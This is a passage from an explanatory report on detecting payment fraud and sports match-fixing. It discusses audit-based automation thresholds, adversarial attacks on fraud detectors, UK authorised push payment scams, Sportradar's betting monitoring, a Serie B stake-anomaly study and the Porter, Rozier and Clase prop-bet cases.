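A card is usually used again while an alert waits for an investigator, and Nguyen and colleagues used these later payments to help judge whether the first was suspicious. A purchase abroad looks less suspicious if the next few come from the same area, as they would on a holiday. On more than 30 million real payments, a model that used both earlier and later purchases beat a similar model that used only earlier ones. Because it needs later purchases, the model can't stop the first payment, but it can move a stolen card up the investigators' queue.

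### Thresholds that depend on fresh evidence

Banks seldom divide payments with a single threshold. They approve low scores, block high ones and send the rest to analysts. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes resetting these thresholds regularly according to how much recent evidence supports them. Analysts audit a random sample of payments, including some that the system would have approved or blocked by itself. The system may then automate a range of scores only if

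error bound from the audits + (allowance per day × average age of the audits) ≤ limit.

Suppose the bank will tolerate fraud in 1 percent of the payments it approves automatically. If 299 audited payments from that range include no fraud, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent when it took the sample. But suppose the audits are 30 days old on average, and the bank assumes that the rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day. The sample must now show a rate below 0.7 percent, which takes 427 payments without a fraud. Once the audits are 100 days old, no number of them is enough. (Deng's full method tests many thresholds and dates at once, so it needs larger samples.)

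The bank has to choose the allowance itself, because Deng proved that no method can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how the rate changes. For example, two banks could have identical records even if their latest approved payments, which have no labels yet, were all honest at one bank and all fraudulent at the other. A fixed daily allowance suits gradual drift better than sudden attacks by thieves who discover a gap and exploit it within hours.

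Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three public data sets, assuming that risk did not change over time. On a set of online payments, the method automated 84 percent of decisions and analysts reviewed 24 percent of cases. On a set of European card payments, the figures were 67 and 46 percent. They add up to more than 100 percent because analysts also audited some automated decisions. On the third set, of Bitcoin transactions, the method automated 81 percent and analysts reviewed 43 percent, so they spent more of their work on audits than on uncertain cases. More audits let a bank start automating sooner, but too many use up the time that automation was meant to save.

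### Simulated fraudsters who adapt

Replaying old payments can't show how fraudsters would respond to a new detector, so some researchers also simulate the fraudsters. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested detectors on two sets of real online-banking records, adding simulated frauds by attackers who knew different amounts about the detector. Between 60 and 100 percent of the frauds escaped, depending on the detector. Extra knowledge made little difference unless the attacker knew everything, so keeping part of the system secret gave little protection in this test. These rates are for skilled attackers and are a poor guide to how often ordinary thieves succeed.

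Research on attacks against fraud detectors borrowed ideas from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains why these methods don't work well for payments. Almost any small change to an image leaves a valid image, but a payment can't have a negative amount. Fraud detectors also use features that depend on the account's history, which the thief can't change, and banks keep updating their detectors as customers' habits change.

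In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) found that common attacks from the wider literature worked poorly against fraud detectors because the attacks were designed for attackers with more knowledge and control than card thieves have. Carminati and colleagues had also found conventional methods hard to apply and designed their own for banking. Lunghi likewise built an attack specifically for card fraud, as a tool for testing a system's security.

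The thesis also presents what Lunghi describes as the first quantitative model of fraudsters in the field. It treats their actions as a response to what they may know, such as the details of the stolen card and the payments they have already made with it. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) used this approach to generate artificial frauds for training detectors by predicting later frauds on a card from earlier ones. On real payments from the company Worldline, the detectors did about as well as those trained with standard methods of adding artificial frauds. Modelling the fraudsters has so far given a better account of what they know but has not clearly improved detection.

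Training a detector against simulated attackers can help more, but it can also make the detector flag more honest payments. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues altered honest bank payments to resemble those of an adaptive fraudster, labelled them as fraud and added them to the training data. When the simulated attackers had limited knowledge of the system, this cut the amount they stole by 32 to 96 percent and sometimes stopped them completely. It also raised the number of honest payments wrongly flagged by 13 to 83 percent, depending on the detector. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues warn that such defences may not be worth the loss of accuracy if nobody is attacking the system in that way.

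### When the account holder makes the payment

The detectors described so far look for signs that someone other than the owner is using a card or account. Criminals can avoid leaving such signs by persuading the owner to pay them. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines authorised push payment (APP) fraud as tricking someone into sending money to a fraudster who pretends to be a genuine payee. Such payments are mostly bank transfers. The customer may use their usual phone and enter the correct passcode, so features that compare the payer with the account's owner show nothing unusual.

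British victims lost £576.4 million in 2025 to fraud in which they authorised the payment themselves, 19 percent more than in 2024, while losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5 percent. Authorised fraud had far fewer cases than unauthorised fraud, 248,070 compared with 3.8 million, but the average loss was about £2,300.

UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal redirects the money, for example by sending a house buyer false account details for their solicitor. Banks can warn customers or check that the name on the receiving account matches the intended payee. Scams in this group caused over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

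In the other group, the money reaches the account the victim intended, but the payee is a fraudster. These scams involve fake investments, online romances and goods that never arrive. Losses rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million, including £221.5 million from investment scams. Checking the payee's name does not help, and customers who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect.

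Labels for these scams can take years to arrive, because victims may believe in an investment or romance for that long. UK Finance counts a case when the bank confirms it, so some of the rise in 2025 reflects scams that began earlier. A model trained on those cases would also learn older scam methods.

Bank staff can sometimes notice signs of fraud that do not appear in the payment data. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise customers who may be victims and to call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. The scheme, which depends on customers coming to a branch, led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million, equal to about a tenth of that year's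 losses to APP fraud.

Banks usually see only the last step of an authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because about 66 percent of cases began online and 17 percent by phone or text message. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to bear more of the cost, which would benefit its members.

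Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud for payments within the scheme's scope. Banks repaid £354.3 million in 2025, or 61 percent of all APP losses (UK Finance, 2026). The Payment Systems Regulator reports a drop in the fraud its rules cover. But the consumer group Which? (2026) points to a sharp rise in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, which the rules don't cover. Criminals may be moving to payments that banks have less financial reason to stop, though the figures alone are not enough to show this.

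### What is known about criminals' use of AI

Generative AI could make scams cheaper to run and more convincing, but there is little evidence of how much it has done so. In the foreword to UK Finance's annual report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection tools, say that criminals use AI to write persuasive impersonation scams and use deepfakes, which are fabricated images or video of people, to open accounts. They don't give a count of either practice. BioCatch recorded a 62 percent rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but it attributed the rise to more manipulation of customers and did not estimate AI's share.

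Which? also states that AI has made scams more sophisticated, but gives no figure. Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments that customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' services, collected comments from firms in the first half of 2026. The comments suggested that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally. They are anecdotal and come from banks that may not know how a criminal produced a message.

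UK Finance's loss figures show the type of scam and where it began, but not whether the criminals used AI. If AI mainly made scams cheaper to attempt, cases would probably rise faster than losses. In 2025, authorised push payment (APP) cases rose by 7 percent and losses by 19 percent, so the average loss per case increased. More convincing scams could explain that, but so could large investment frauds from earlier years that victims reported only in 2025.

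## Football match-fixing: finding manipulation in betting odds and stakes

Banks learn of many card frauds from cardholders' complaints, but the victims of a fixed football match seldom know about the fix. Bookmakers and honest bettors lose money on fixed matches, but they lose money on honest ones too, and the people who arranged the fix have good reason to keep quiet. Monitors therefore look for unusual betting, because anyone who wants to profit from a fix through gambling has to place a bet.

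Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity at Stake*, consider second- and third-division leagues especially prone to fixing, because players and referees there earn little while the public still bets heavily. Late-season matches with little at stake are also vulnerable. Corruption isn't limited to players, and a 2025 betting scandal in Turkey also involved referees and club presidents.

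### How odds express a probability

Decimal odds are the amount a bookmaker pays on a winning bet for each euro staked. On 29 February 2020, Chievo Verona and Livorno were level at 0–0 after 36 minutes of a match in Serie B, Italy's second division, and a bookmaker offered odds of 5.5 on a Livorno win. A bet at those odds breaks even in the long run if it wins once in every 5.5 attempts, so the odds correspond to a probability of 18.2 percent.

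That figure is slightly too high because bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.20 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. These odds correspond to probabilities of 50, 31.25 and 25 percent, which add up to 106.25 percent. Dividing each by 1.0625 gives 47.1, 29.4 and 23.5 percent, which add up to 100. After removing the margin, Winkelmann and colleagues put Livorno's chance at 16.6 percent.

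Bookmakers begin with a forecast. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) describes models that use past results, player statistics, injuries, the weather and opinions on social media. Bookmakers then adjust the odds to the bets they receive or expect. If bettors stake a lot of money on one team, bookmakers lower its odds and raise the others, which limits their losses if that team wins. The odds therefore reflect bettors' behaviour as well as the bookmaker's forecast.

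### How a fix separates the odds from the forecast

A monitor can make its own forecast from public information and compare it with the market. Suppose two teams usually produce 2.7 goals in a 90-minute match, and the score is 0–0 after an hour. If goals arrive independently and at a steady rate, the last half hour should bring 0.9 goals on average, and the probability of exactly k goals is

e^(−0.9) × 0.9^k / k!.

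This gives 40.7 percent for no goals, 36.6 percent for one and 16.5 percent for two. The chance of three or more is about 6 percent, so fair odds on that would be about 16, and they should lengthen with every minute without a goal.

Suppose fixers have paid the defenders on one side to concede. They bet on three or more goals, and bookmakers respond by cutting the odds to 5, which corresponds to a 20 percent chance. The monitor's forecast is still 6 percent because it assumes both teams are playing honestly. If no red card or injury explains the difference, the monitor has a reason to investigate.

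Odds can also differ from a monitor's forecast when a match is honest. Some bettors may have heard early about an injured striker, or a team safe from relegation may be saving its energy. Bettors sometimes overrate outsiders or back popular clubs out of loyalty. The forecast may also be poor. Even in a perfectly efficient market, some odds will look wrong by chance. Simulations that Winkelmann and colleagues cite suggest that chance accounts for most of the oddities researchers have reported in pre-match odds.

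### Sportradar's monitoring system

The best-known monitor is Sportradar, a sports data company. UEFA's *Betting Fraud Detection System* (2013) describes the system that European football's governing body ran with Sportradar. The system tracked odds at all the major European and Asian bookmakers, before and during matches, in the markets for the result, the total number of goals, and the Asian handicap, in which one team starts with an imaginary lead or deficit. UEFA sent reports from the system to integrity officers in each country, who could open an investigation and work with the police.

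Sportradar has used AI in its fraud detection since 2018, according to Front Office Sports' *Match Fixing Hasn't Slowed. What's New*. The current version tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers and the activity of individual accounts at hundreds of betting operators. Software flags unusual patterns, and human analysts review every alert before anyone acts on it. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* gives an example in which accounts that rarely bet on corner kicks suddenly placed similar amounts on them within short periods. The odds on the match result stayed stable, so monitoring those odds alone would not have revealed the pattern.

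The company also collects information beyond betting data. Sportradar's *Anti-Match-Fixing Detection* describes analysts who search social media for rumours of fixing and track the travel of people they suspect. Since January 2025, betting operators have also been able to report suspicious bets to one another through a Sportradar platform.

Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026) reports that the company monitored more than a million events in 70 sports in 2025 and found 1,116 suspicious matches, 618 of them in football. AI analysis identified 682 of the 1,116, up from 436 in 2024. Sportradar presents this increase as a sign of greater precision, but the number of flagged matches doesn't show what share of them were fixed. The total was almost the same as the 1,128 found in 2024, so AI may mostly have flagged matches that the older methods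 would have found anyway.

The AI counts are also hard to compare over time. Front Office Sports reported that AI helped to flag 73 percent of the 1,329 suspicious matches in 2023, or about 970. Either the number fell by more than half in 2024, or "helping to flag" a match and "identifying" it are different measures.

Sportradar is a NASDAQ-listed company. It offers its monitoring free to federations and leagues, and more than 50 licensed betting operators in the United States and Brazil rely on it to meet their regulators' integrity requirements. The company benefits if people believe both that fixing is a serious threat and that its monitoring works. Its own analysts decide which matches count as suspicious, and it publishes the totals.

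### Why most alerts could be false

Fixed matches, like fraudulent card payments, are rare. If 1,000 of a million matches are fixed, a detector that flags 90 percent of fixed matches and 1 percent of honest ones, as in the earlier card example, raises 10,890 alerts. Only about 8 percent of those alerts are correct. A bank can settle most of its alerts by phoning the cardholder, but a match monitor can't settle alerts by asking the players, who may be involved in the fix.

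A stricter threshold removes false alerts but also misses more fixes. The table shows how this might work, with invented detection rates.

| Fixed matches flagged | Honest matches flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (90%) | 9,990 (1%) | 10,890 | 8% |
| 600 (60%) | 999 (0.1%) | 1,599 | 38% |
| 300 (30%) | 100 (0.01%) | 400 | 75% |

Human review can also remove false alerts. If analysts dismissed 95 percent of the false alerts in the first row and 10 percent of the correct ones, about 500 honest matches and 810 fixed ones would remain, so 62 percent of the alerts left would be correct. The result depends on how well analysts can tell fixed matches from honest ones, and measuring that requires knowing which matches were fixed.

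Sportradar's published list is far shorter than the 10,890 alerts in the example. Even if all 1,116 matches on it were honest, the company would have wrongly listed only about 0.11 percent of the matches it monitored. The false positive rate can therefore sound negligible whether all, some or none of the listed matches were fixed.

### Betting evidence before sports tribunals

An alert becomes much stronger when separate evidence supports it. In the example above, an alert raises the chance that a match was fixed from 0.1 to about 8 percent. If video also shows a defender making strange errors that are ten times as common in fixed matches as in honest ones, and such errors are otherwise unrelated to the betting, the chance rises to 47 percent. A witness statement that is also ten times as likely when a match was fixed raises it to 90 percent.

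Lawyers reach a similar conclusion without calculation. Football Legal's *The Skënderbeu case a step forward to combat match fixing* treats irregular betting as grounds to infer that a match may have been fixed. But to meet the standard of proof, a report should also draw on evidence such as players' behaviour, witness statements and what each team had at stake.

In April 2018, UEFA's appeals body excluded the Albanian club KS Skënderbeu from European club competitions for ten years and fined it €1 million for involvement in attempts to arrange matches. The Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed the club's appeal in July 2019, finding the reports from UEFA's detection system thorough enough to support the conclusion that the club had been involved in match-fixing. The club then lost an appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which, according to UEFA, confirmed that the detection system was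 credible and reliable.

UEFA had already called the 2019 award "further confirmation" of the system's reliability, and Sportradar now advertises the system as "CAS-endorsed". UEFA was a party to the case, and the ruling concerned reports about one club. Prosecutors tend to bring their strongest cases, so success before a tribunal is weak evidence of how many ordinary alerts are right.

The number of sanctions doesn't show how accurate the alerts are either. Sportradar supported 125 sporting sanctions in 2025, but dividing that by the 1,116 flags doesn't give the share that were right, because one fixed match may lead to sanctions against several people and cases can concern matches from earlier years. Many fixes will never lead to a sanction, because nobody confesses and investigators can't compel witnesses to talk.

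### Three seasons of Serie B

Winkelmann and colleagues studied stakes, the amounts people bet, as well as odds. A large European bookmaker gave them second-by-second records of live betting on 1,097 Serie B matches from 2018/19 to 2020/21. They chose the league partly for its history of match-fixing. A scandal in 2011–12 led to penalties for clubs and players, and in 2015 investigators found that Catania's management had fixed five matches to avoid relegation.

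The researchers added up the money staked on each team in each minute, and divided all the stakes by the same undisclosed number to keep the bookmaker's figures confidential. In the resulting units, the median amount was 0.37, the mean 1.19 and the largest 257, so a few amounts were far larger than the typical one.

To decide whether a stake is unusual, a monitor first has to know what is usual at that moment of that match. Winkelmann and colleagues used a *state-space model*, which estimates a hidden quantity from its visible effects. Here the hidden quantity is how active the betting market is. In simplified form, the model is

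log(stake on a team) = η + s + random variation,

s now = 0.985 × s a minute ago + effect of recent events + random change.

The term η covers known facts about the team and the match, such as the team's popularity with bettors, its pre-match chance of winning, the score and any red cards. The term s is the hidden level of activity. The value 0.985 means that a burst of activity loses half its strength in about 46 minutes. A goal by the underdog raises activity, while a goal by the favourite lowers it.

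In ordinary betting, the typical stake on a team is estimated to roughly triple when an opposing player is sent off. Each extra goal in the team's lead raises the stake by about half, and the half-time break raises it by 22 percent. The monitor adjusts for these effects because it would otherwise flag every dramatic match.

For each minute, the model uses the stakes up to that point to predict a range of likely amounts. The researchers flagged a minute if the predicted chance of a stake at least that large was 0.2 percent or less. They flagged 195 minutes in 174 matches, with an average stake of 23.25, about 19 times the overall mean.

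A rule like this produces flags even when every match is honest. The data contained about 213,000 observations, each covering one team in one minute of open betting. If the model were exactly right, the rule would flag about 400 of them by chance. It flagged only 195, which suggests that the model overestimates how often very large bets arrive. The number of flags is therefore not evidence of manipulation in Serie B.

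### What happened after the large bets

If fixers had placed these bets, the teams they backed should have done unusually well. Winkelmann and colleagues found the opposite.

| | Flagged minutes | All minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning implied by the odds | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Backed team scored within three minutes | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Opponent scored within three minutes | 6.2% | 3.1% |

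In 175 cases, the researchers flagged the bets on one team in a match. The backed team won 30 times (17.1 percent), while the odds implied roughly 41 wins. Betting the same amount each time would have lost 40 percent of the money staked, far more than the bookmaker's average margin of 8.7 percent.

The 20 most extreme minutes did little better, with three winning bets and a loss of 26 percent. One of the three was on Livorno against Chievo, in the minute described earlier. The model gave stakes above 2.34 units only a 1 percent chance, but bettors staked 51.52 units, and Livorno won 1–0. Someone monitoring only this match might have found it highly suspicious, but 17 of the 20 bets lost.

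The most persistent pattern appeared in Lecce's home match against Brescia on 9 February 2021. Betting on Brescia crossed the threshold in four of the minutes before half-time and came close in a fifth. Lecce scored twice early in the second half, but Brescia recovered to draw 2–2, so bets on a Brescia win lost.

Many of the 20 most extreme stakes may have an innocent explanation. Fourteen are close to 51, 77 or 103 units, which are roughly in the ratio 2:3:4. These could be single customers betting round sums, such as €5,000, €7,500 and €10,000, though the scaling hides the true amounts. Records of individual accounts would show whether one wealthy customer or a coordinated group was responsible, but the researchers had only totals.

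Winkelmann and colleagues reasonably conclude that their analysis provides no evidence that the flagged bets reflect match-fixing, but this does not show that the league was clean. A few fixes could be among the 30 wins. Fixers could also have used other bookmakers, or bets other than those on a team to win, the only kind the study covered. In the football matches that Sportradar found suspicious in 2025, the target was the final result alone in only 10 percent of cases, a high number of goals in 26 percent, and a combination of results in 41 percent.

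The study also used the same matches to build the model and to look for outliers. If fixers had bet heavily on one team all season, their bets would have raised that team's average stake, which the model treats as normal. Winkelmann and colleagues recommend fitting the model on earlier seasons and testing it on a later one, as a bookmaker would have to do.

### Seasons with known fixes

None of the 1,097 matches is known to have been fixed, so the researchers could not count how many fixes the model caught or how many of its flags were false. They could check only what followed the flagged bets. An earlier study of Serie B by Ötting and others (2018) covered seasons in which investigators had established that some matches were fixed. It combined odds with the amounts staked before kick-off, and used a method that predicts the whole range of likely values instead of just the average. According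 to Winkelmann and colleagues, it identified suspicious matches in those seasons.

Known fixes are a much better test because a detector can fail it. But investigators have usually proved only some of the fixes in a season, so the remaining matches include both honest ones and undiscovered fixes. If a detector flags one of these, nobody can tell whether it is wrong. The proven cases may also be the clumsier ones, or those that investigators found because the betting looked odd. A detector based on betting patterns will naturally do well on fixes that were found that way.

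A test on past scandals also provides little evidence about fixes arranged for reasons other than betting profit. Catania's management, for example, wanted to avoid relegation. If nobody in such a scheme bets, the odds and stakes will look normal.

### How fixers can hide their bets

A betting market is *liquid* if people stake so much that one more bet makes little difference. Suppose customers normally stake €20,000 on a small match, with €8,000, or 40 percent, on the away team. If fixers bet another €20,000 on the away team, its share rises to 70 percent, and bookmakers will probably cut its odds sharply. In a match that attracts €2 million in the same proportions, the same bet raises the away team's share to only 40.6 percent.

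Larger bets can also leave the odds unchanged. Suppose customers normally stake €1 million on a match, again with 40 percent on the away team, and fixers add €200,000 to that. The away team's share rises to 50 percent, so bookmakers raise the odds on a home win and a draw. Attracted by those odds, other bettors stake another €300,000 on them. This brings the away team's share back to 40 percent, and the odds return to their original level. But total stakes have grown from €1 million to €1.5 million, so a monitor that also tracks stakes can still detect the unusual betting. Winkelmann and colleagues cite this as a benefit of the 2018 study's approach.

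Fixers can respond to a monitor of stakes by splitting their bets. The Serie B model judges each minute separately, and Winkelmann and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a steady increase over many minutes. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and a fixer wants to stake 54. A single bet would trigger an alert, but 9 units a minute for six minutes would not. The later bets may be even harder to detect, because the model estimates the market's activity from recent stakes, so the first few heavy minutes raise its prediction for the next ones.

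Fixers can also divide their money among accounts, bookmakers and countries. No single body monitors all the betting in the world, and one bookmaker sees only its own customers. Small markets such as corner kicks draw less attention, but there is also less money in them to hide behind, as the accounts that Sportradar caught discovered. (Bets on a single action by one player raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

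Odds on an unlikely result usually lengthen as a match nears its end, so Winkelmann and colleagues suggest that fixers may bet late. Live betting featured in 77 percent of the football matches that Sportradar found suspicious in 2025, but 71 percent of the suspect activity in these matches took place in the first half. Fixers may accept shorter odds in return for a busier market, or suspicious bets may be easier to recognise early in a match, before goals and red cards complicate the odds.

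### What a fall in flagged matches can show

Sportradar's total for 2025 fell by 12 matches, or 1 percent, which its press release describes as a worldwide decline in match-fixing. Chance alone could easily change a count of this size by 30 or more from one year to the next. The counts also change after publication. Winkelmann and colleagues cite Sportradar's original figure of 721 suspicious football matches for 2024, but the later report gives 730. A similar revision of the 2025 figures would remove most of the decline.

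Sportradar also reports that the rate of suspicious matches fell from one in 608 in 2024 to one in 709 in 2025. These rates imply that it counted about 686,000 and 791,000 matches in the two years, fewer than the million events in the press release. The number of suspicious matches barely changed, so nearly all of the fall comes from counting more matches. Adding more table tennis would lower the overall rate even if fixers behaved as before, because its rate is one in 3,700, compared with one in 326 for football. Table tennis already makes up about 240,000 of the matches counted.

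The fall in football is more substantial. Suspicious matches dropped from 730 to 618, too large a change to be chance if the cases were independent. They fell by 28 percent in Europe and 37 percent in South America, but rose by 92 percent in Africa, from 51 to 98. Sportradar attributes the decline in Europe to tougher sanctions and better cooperation between countries, and believes fixers are moving to places with weaker controls. In other sports, the total rose by 25 percent.

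Those explanations are plausible, but the same figures could arise if European fixers had learned to avoid detection. Suppose there are 1,000 fixes in one year and a monitor catches 70 percent of them, producing 700 flags. The next year there are 1,200 fixes and it catches half, producing 600 flags. The number of flags has fallen by 14 percent even though fixing has risen by 20 percent.

The number of suspicious cricket matches Sportradar identified rose from 16 to 59 in 2025, an increase the company attributes partly to its more powerful AI system. Worse detection could likewise lower a count. Sportradar calls its figures "indicative" and notes that it does not monitor every sport or competition in the same way.

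Evidence from outside the betting markets could help separate changes in fixing from changes in detection. Suppose police tapping a criminal group's phones learn of 40 fixed matches, and the monitor had already flagged 24 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of 60 percent. If police found 50 such matches the next year and the monitor had flagged 20, the rate would have dropped to 40 percent, and a fall in flags would not show that fixing had declined. The comparison works only if the police did not use the monitor's alerts to choose whose phones to tap. It also would not show how many of the other flagged matches were honest.

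## Rigged pitches and early exits: bets on events one player controls

Fixing the result of a football match usually takes several players or a referee, and the club can lose its place in the league. But some bets depend on a single player, who can decide them in a few seconds. A *proposition bet*, or prop bet, is a bet on one detail of a game instead of the result, such as how many points a basketball player scores. Legal sports betting has spread to 39 American states since the Supreme Court allowed it in 2018, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors have since accused several professional athletes of helping gamblers win prop bets.

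### What one player can settle

In baseball, a pitcher throws towards a batter, who tries to hit the ball. If the throw misses the strike zone, an area above home plate, and the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls it a "ball". Four balls let the batter walk to first base, so one deliberate ball usually does little harm. American bookmakers took bets on whether a particular pitch would be a ball or hit the batter, and on whether it would be faster than a set speed, such as 94.95 miles per hour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two Cleveland Guardians pitchers describes both kinds of bet.

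Major League Baseball (MLB) regards most prop bets as fairly safe because they depend on many events and more than one person. MLB (2025) argues that bets on single pitches are riskier because one player can determine the event, and it may not matter to the game.

But the number of events is an imperfect guide to the risk. A basketball player's points total depends on teammates, opponents and perhaps half an hour of play. Bookmakers set a line, say 7.5 points, and take bets on whether the player will score more or fewer. A player cannot be sure of scoring eight points, but can almost guarantee scoring fewer by leaving the court after three minutes.

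A forecast of a player's performance doesn't reflect the player's plan to rig an event. Suppose a pitcher has opened 40 percent of innings with a ball, and a model that allows for the batter and the score estimates a 42 percent chance of a ball to open the next inning. If the pitcher has already decided to throw one, the true chance is close to 100 percent. But that decision doesn't change any of the model's inputs, so its estimate is still 42 percent.

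### Jontay Porter

Jontay Porter, a center for the Toronto Raptors, played only briefly in games on 26 January and 20 March 2024. He scored no points in either and left saying he was injured or ill. Gamblers who knew he would leave early had bet that his statistics would fall below the totals set by sportsbooks, according to ABC News' *Second gambler admits trying to cash in on scheme*. One of them placed bets on the March game that would have won more than $1 million, according to a court complaint.

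A betting company became suspicious and blocked much of the payout, according to ABC News' *Man pleads guilty in betting scheme that ensnared ex-NBA player Jontay Porter*. CBS Sports' *Ex-NBA player Jontay Porter pleads guilty for wire fraud after betting scandal* reports that the gamblers netted $1 million, but the complaint suggests that this is what they stood to collect. A National Basketball Association (NBA) investigation found that Porter had left both games after gamblers placed large bets on his unders. Front Office Sports' *Banned Jontay Porter Pleads Guilty in Gambling Case* reports that prosecutors also produced text messages between Porter and four others that revealed the scheme.

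The NBA banned Porter for life in April 2024. In July he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He had joined the scheme to clear his gambling debts. At least two of the gamblers also pleaded guilty.

### Terry Rozier

In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Terry Rozier, then with the Miami Heat, over bets on a game he had played for the Charlotte Hornets on 23 March 2023. They allege he conspired with gamblers to manipulate prop bets on his performance. Rozier pleaded not guilty that December (James, 2026, *Sportradar Report*). His lawyers say he didn't know anyone was betting on his statistics and never agreed to change how he played.

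One disputed piece of evidence is a text message that Deniro Laster, Rozier's friend and co-defendant, sent six days after the game: "Don't tell chum 'bout the bet." According to Reuters' *Terry Rozier asks judge to throw out charges from gambling probe* (2026), Rozier's lawyers say "chum" is Rozier's nickname, and argue that nobody would hide a bet from the person who had supposedly sold it. Prosecutors reply that they have evidence from several sources that the messages were not about sports betting. Betting records can't settle what Rozier knew, because they contain only who bet, how much and when.

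The case had not reached a jury by early December 2026. Law360's *Ex-NBA Star Can't Move NY Betting Trial, Friend Loses Bail* reported that a judge refused in August to move the trial from Brooklyn to Florida. In October a Missouri gambler accused of conspiring to rig prop bets pleaded guilty, and Rozier and Laster asked for separate trials, according to Law360's *NBA Bettor Pleads Out, Rozier And Pal Seek Separate Trials*.

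### Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz

Emmanuel Clase was one of baseball's best relief pitchers, the pitchers who replace the starter during a game. According to prosecutors, the scheme started in spring 2023, when an old friend from his native Dominican Republic moved in with him and passed tips to betting partners. They say Clase usually agreed to throw a ball or a pitch slower than most of his others, often as his first pitch to a batter. His teammate Luis Ortiz allegedly joined the scheme in June 2025. The table lists some of the bets that the U.S. Department of Justice described when it charged the two pitchers in November 2025.

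| Date | Pitcher | What the bettors backed | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Clase | Faster than 94.95 mph | Won $27,000 |
| 3 June 2023 | Clase | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $38,000 |
| 7 June 2023 | Clase | Ball, slower than 94.95 mph | Won $58,000 |
| 26 April 2025 | Clase | Slower than 97.95 mph | Won $11,000 |
| 28 May 2025 | Clase | Ball | Lost |
| 15 June 2025 | Ortiz | Ball | Staked $13,000, received $26,000 |
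| 27 June 2025 | Ortiz | Ball | Staked $18,000, received $37,000 |

A pitcher doesn't fully control the result of a pitch. Clase's pitch on 28 May appeared to be outside the strike zone, but the batter swung at it, so it counted as a strike. Although the Guardians won the game, Clase answered a message from one of the losing bettors with a picture of a sad puppy, according to the indictment.

A deliberate ball can also hurt the team more than the pitcher expects. On 27 June, the batter who received Ortiz's allegedly rigged pitch hit a home run later in the same turn at bat, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026).

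On 7 December 2026, the jury convicted Clase of two kinds of fraud conspiracy, conspiracy to influence games by bribery, and money laundering conspiracy. It convicted Ortiz only of money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of the other three charges, so the claim that he rigged two pitches remains an allegation. The jury also convicted Robinson Vasquez, a bettor and associate of Clase, of wire fraud conspiracy. Prosecutors said gamblers won at least $460,000 using inside information about Clase's and Ortiz's pitches. The judge has not yet set a sentencing date.

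Clase's lawyers argued that he had chosen his pitches for ordinary strategic reasons and that a conman was responsible for the bets. If Clase had tipped off a bettor about a pitch he would have thrown anyway, he would have leaked inside information without manipulating the outcome. The bet on 19 May 2023 could have been based on such a leak, since it required only a fast pitch, and Clase was known for throwing them.

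### How investigators built the baseball case

The first warning came in June 2025, when the monitoring firm IC360 alerted bookmakers to bets placed in Ohio, New York and New Jersey on two of Ortiz's pitches, each the first of an inning, according to a Sports Illustrated report citing ESPN. The league began investigating within days after the bookmaker FanDuel flagged bets on the second pitch. On 11 July the FBI took both players' phones.

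Prosecutors used phone evidence to connect the bets to the players. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Clase texted one of the bettors during a game on 26 April 2025, and the two then spoke for about two minutes. Four minutes after the call, the group won its bets on his pitch. Bloomberg Law's *MLB Pitcher Used 'Rooster' Texts to Tip Off Bettors, US Says* (2026) reports that prosecutors later retrieved messages with coded words such as "rooster" and "chicken", and added at least five games to the charges. The defence said these conversations were about cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic.

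Investigators also traced accounts and cash. One bettor allegedly used accounts at two bookmakers and had someone else open a third. Bank cameras filmed Clase withdrawing $50,000 before the game on 27 June, and about an hour later a bettor deposited $15,000 at the same branch. Several small-time gamblers testified that they had bet on inside information.

### Whether a model of play could have found the schemes

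A single ball is very weak evidence that the pitcher rigged the pitch. Suppose that pitchers rig one first pitch in 10,000, that a rigged pitch is always a ball, and that 40 percent of honest first pitches are balls. Then 10,000 first pitches would include about 4,000 honest balls and one rigged ball, so a monitor that had only the results would have almost no reason to suspect any one of them.

A pitcher's long-run average doesn't help much either. Prosecutors focused on 18 of Clase's pitches over three seasons. Suppose a pitcher throws 2,500 pitches in that time and would normally throw 35 percent of them, or 875, as balls. Deliberately throwing 18 balls adds only about 12 to the total, because six of those pitches would probably have been balls anyway. Chance alone commonly moves the total by about 24 in either direction.

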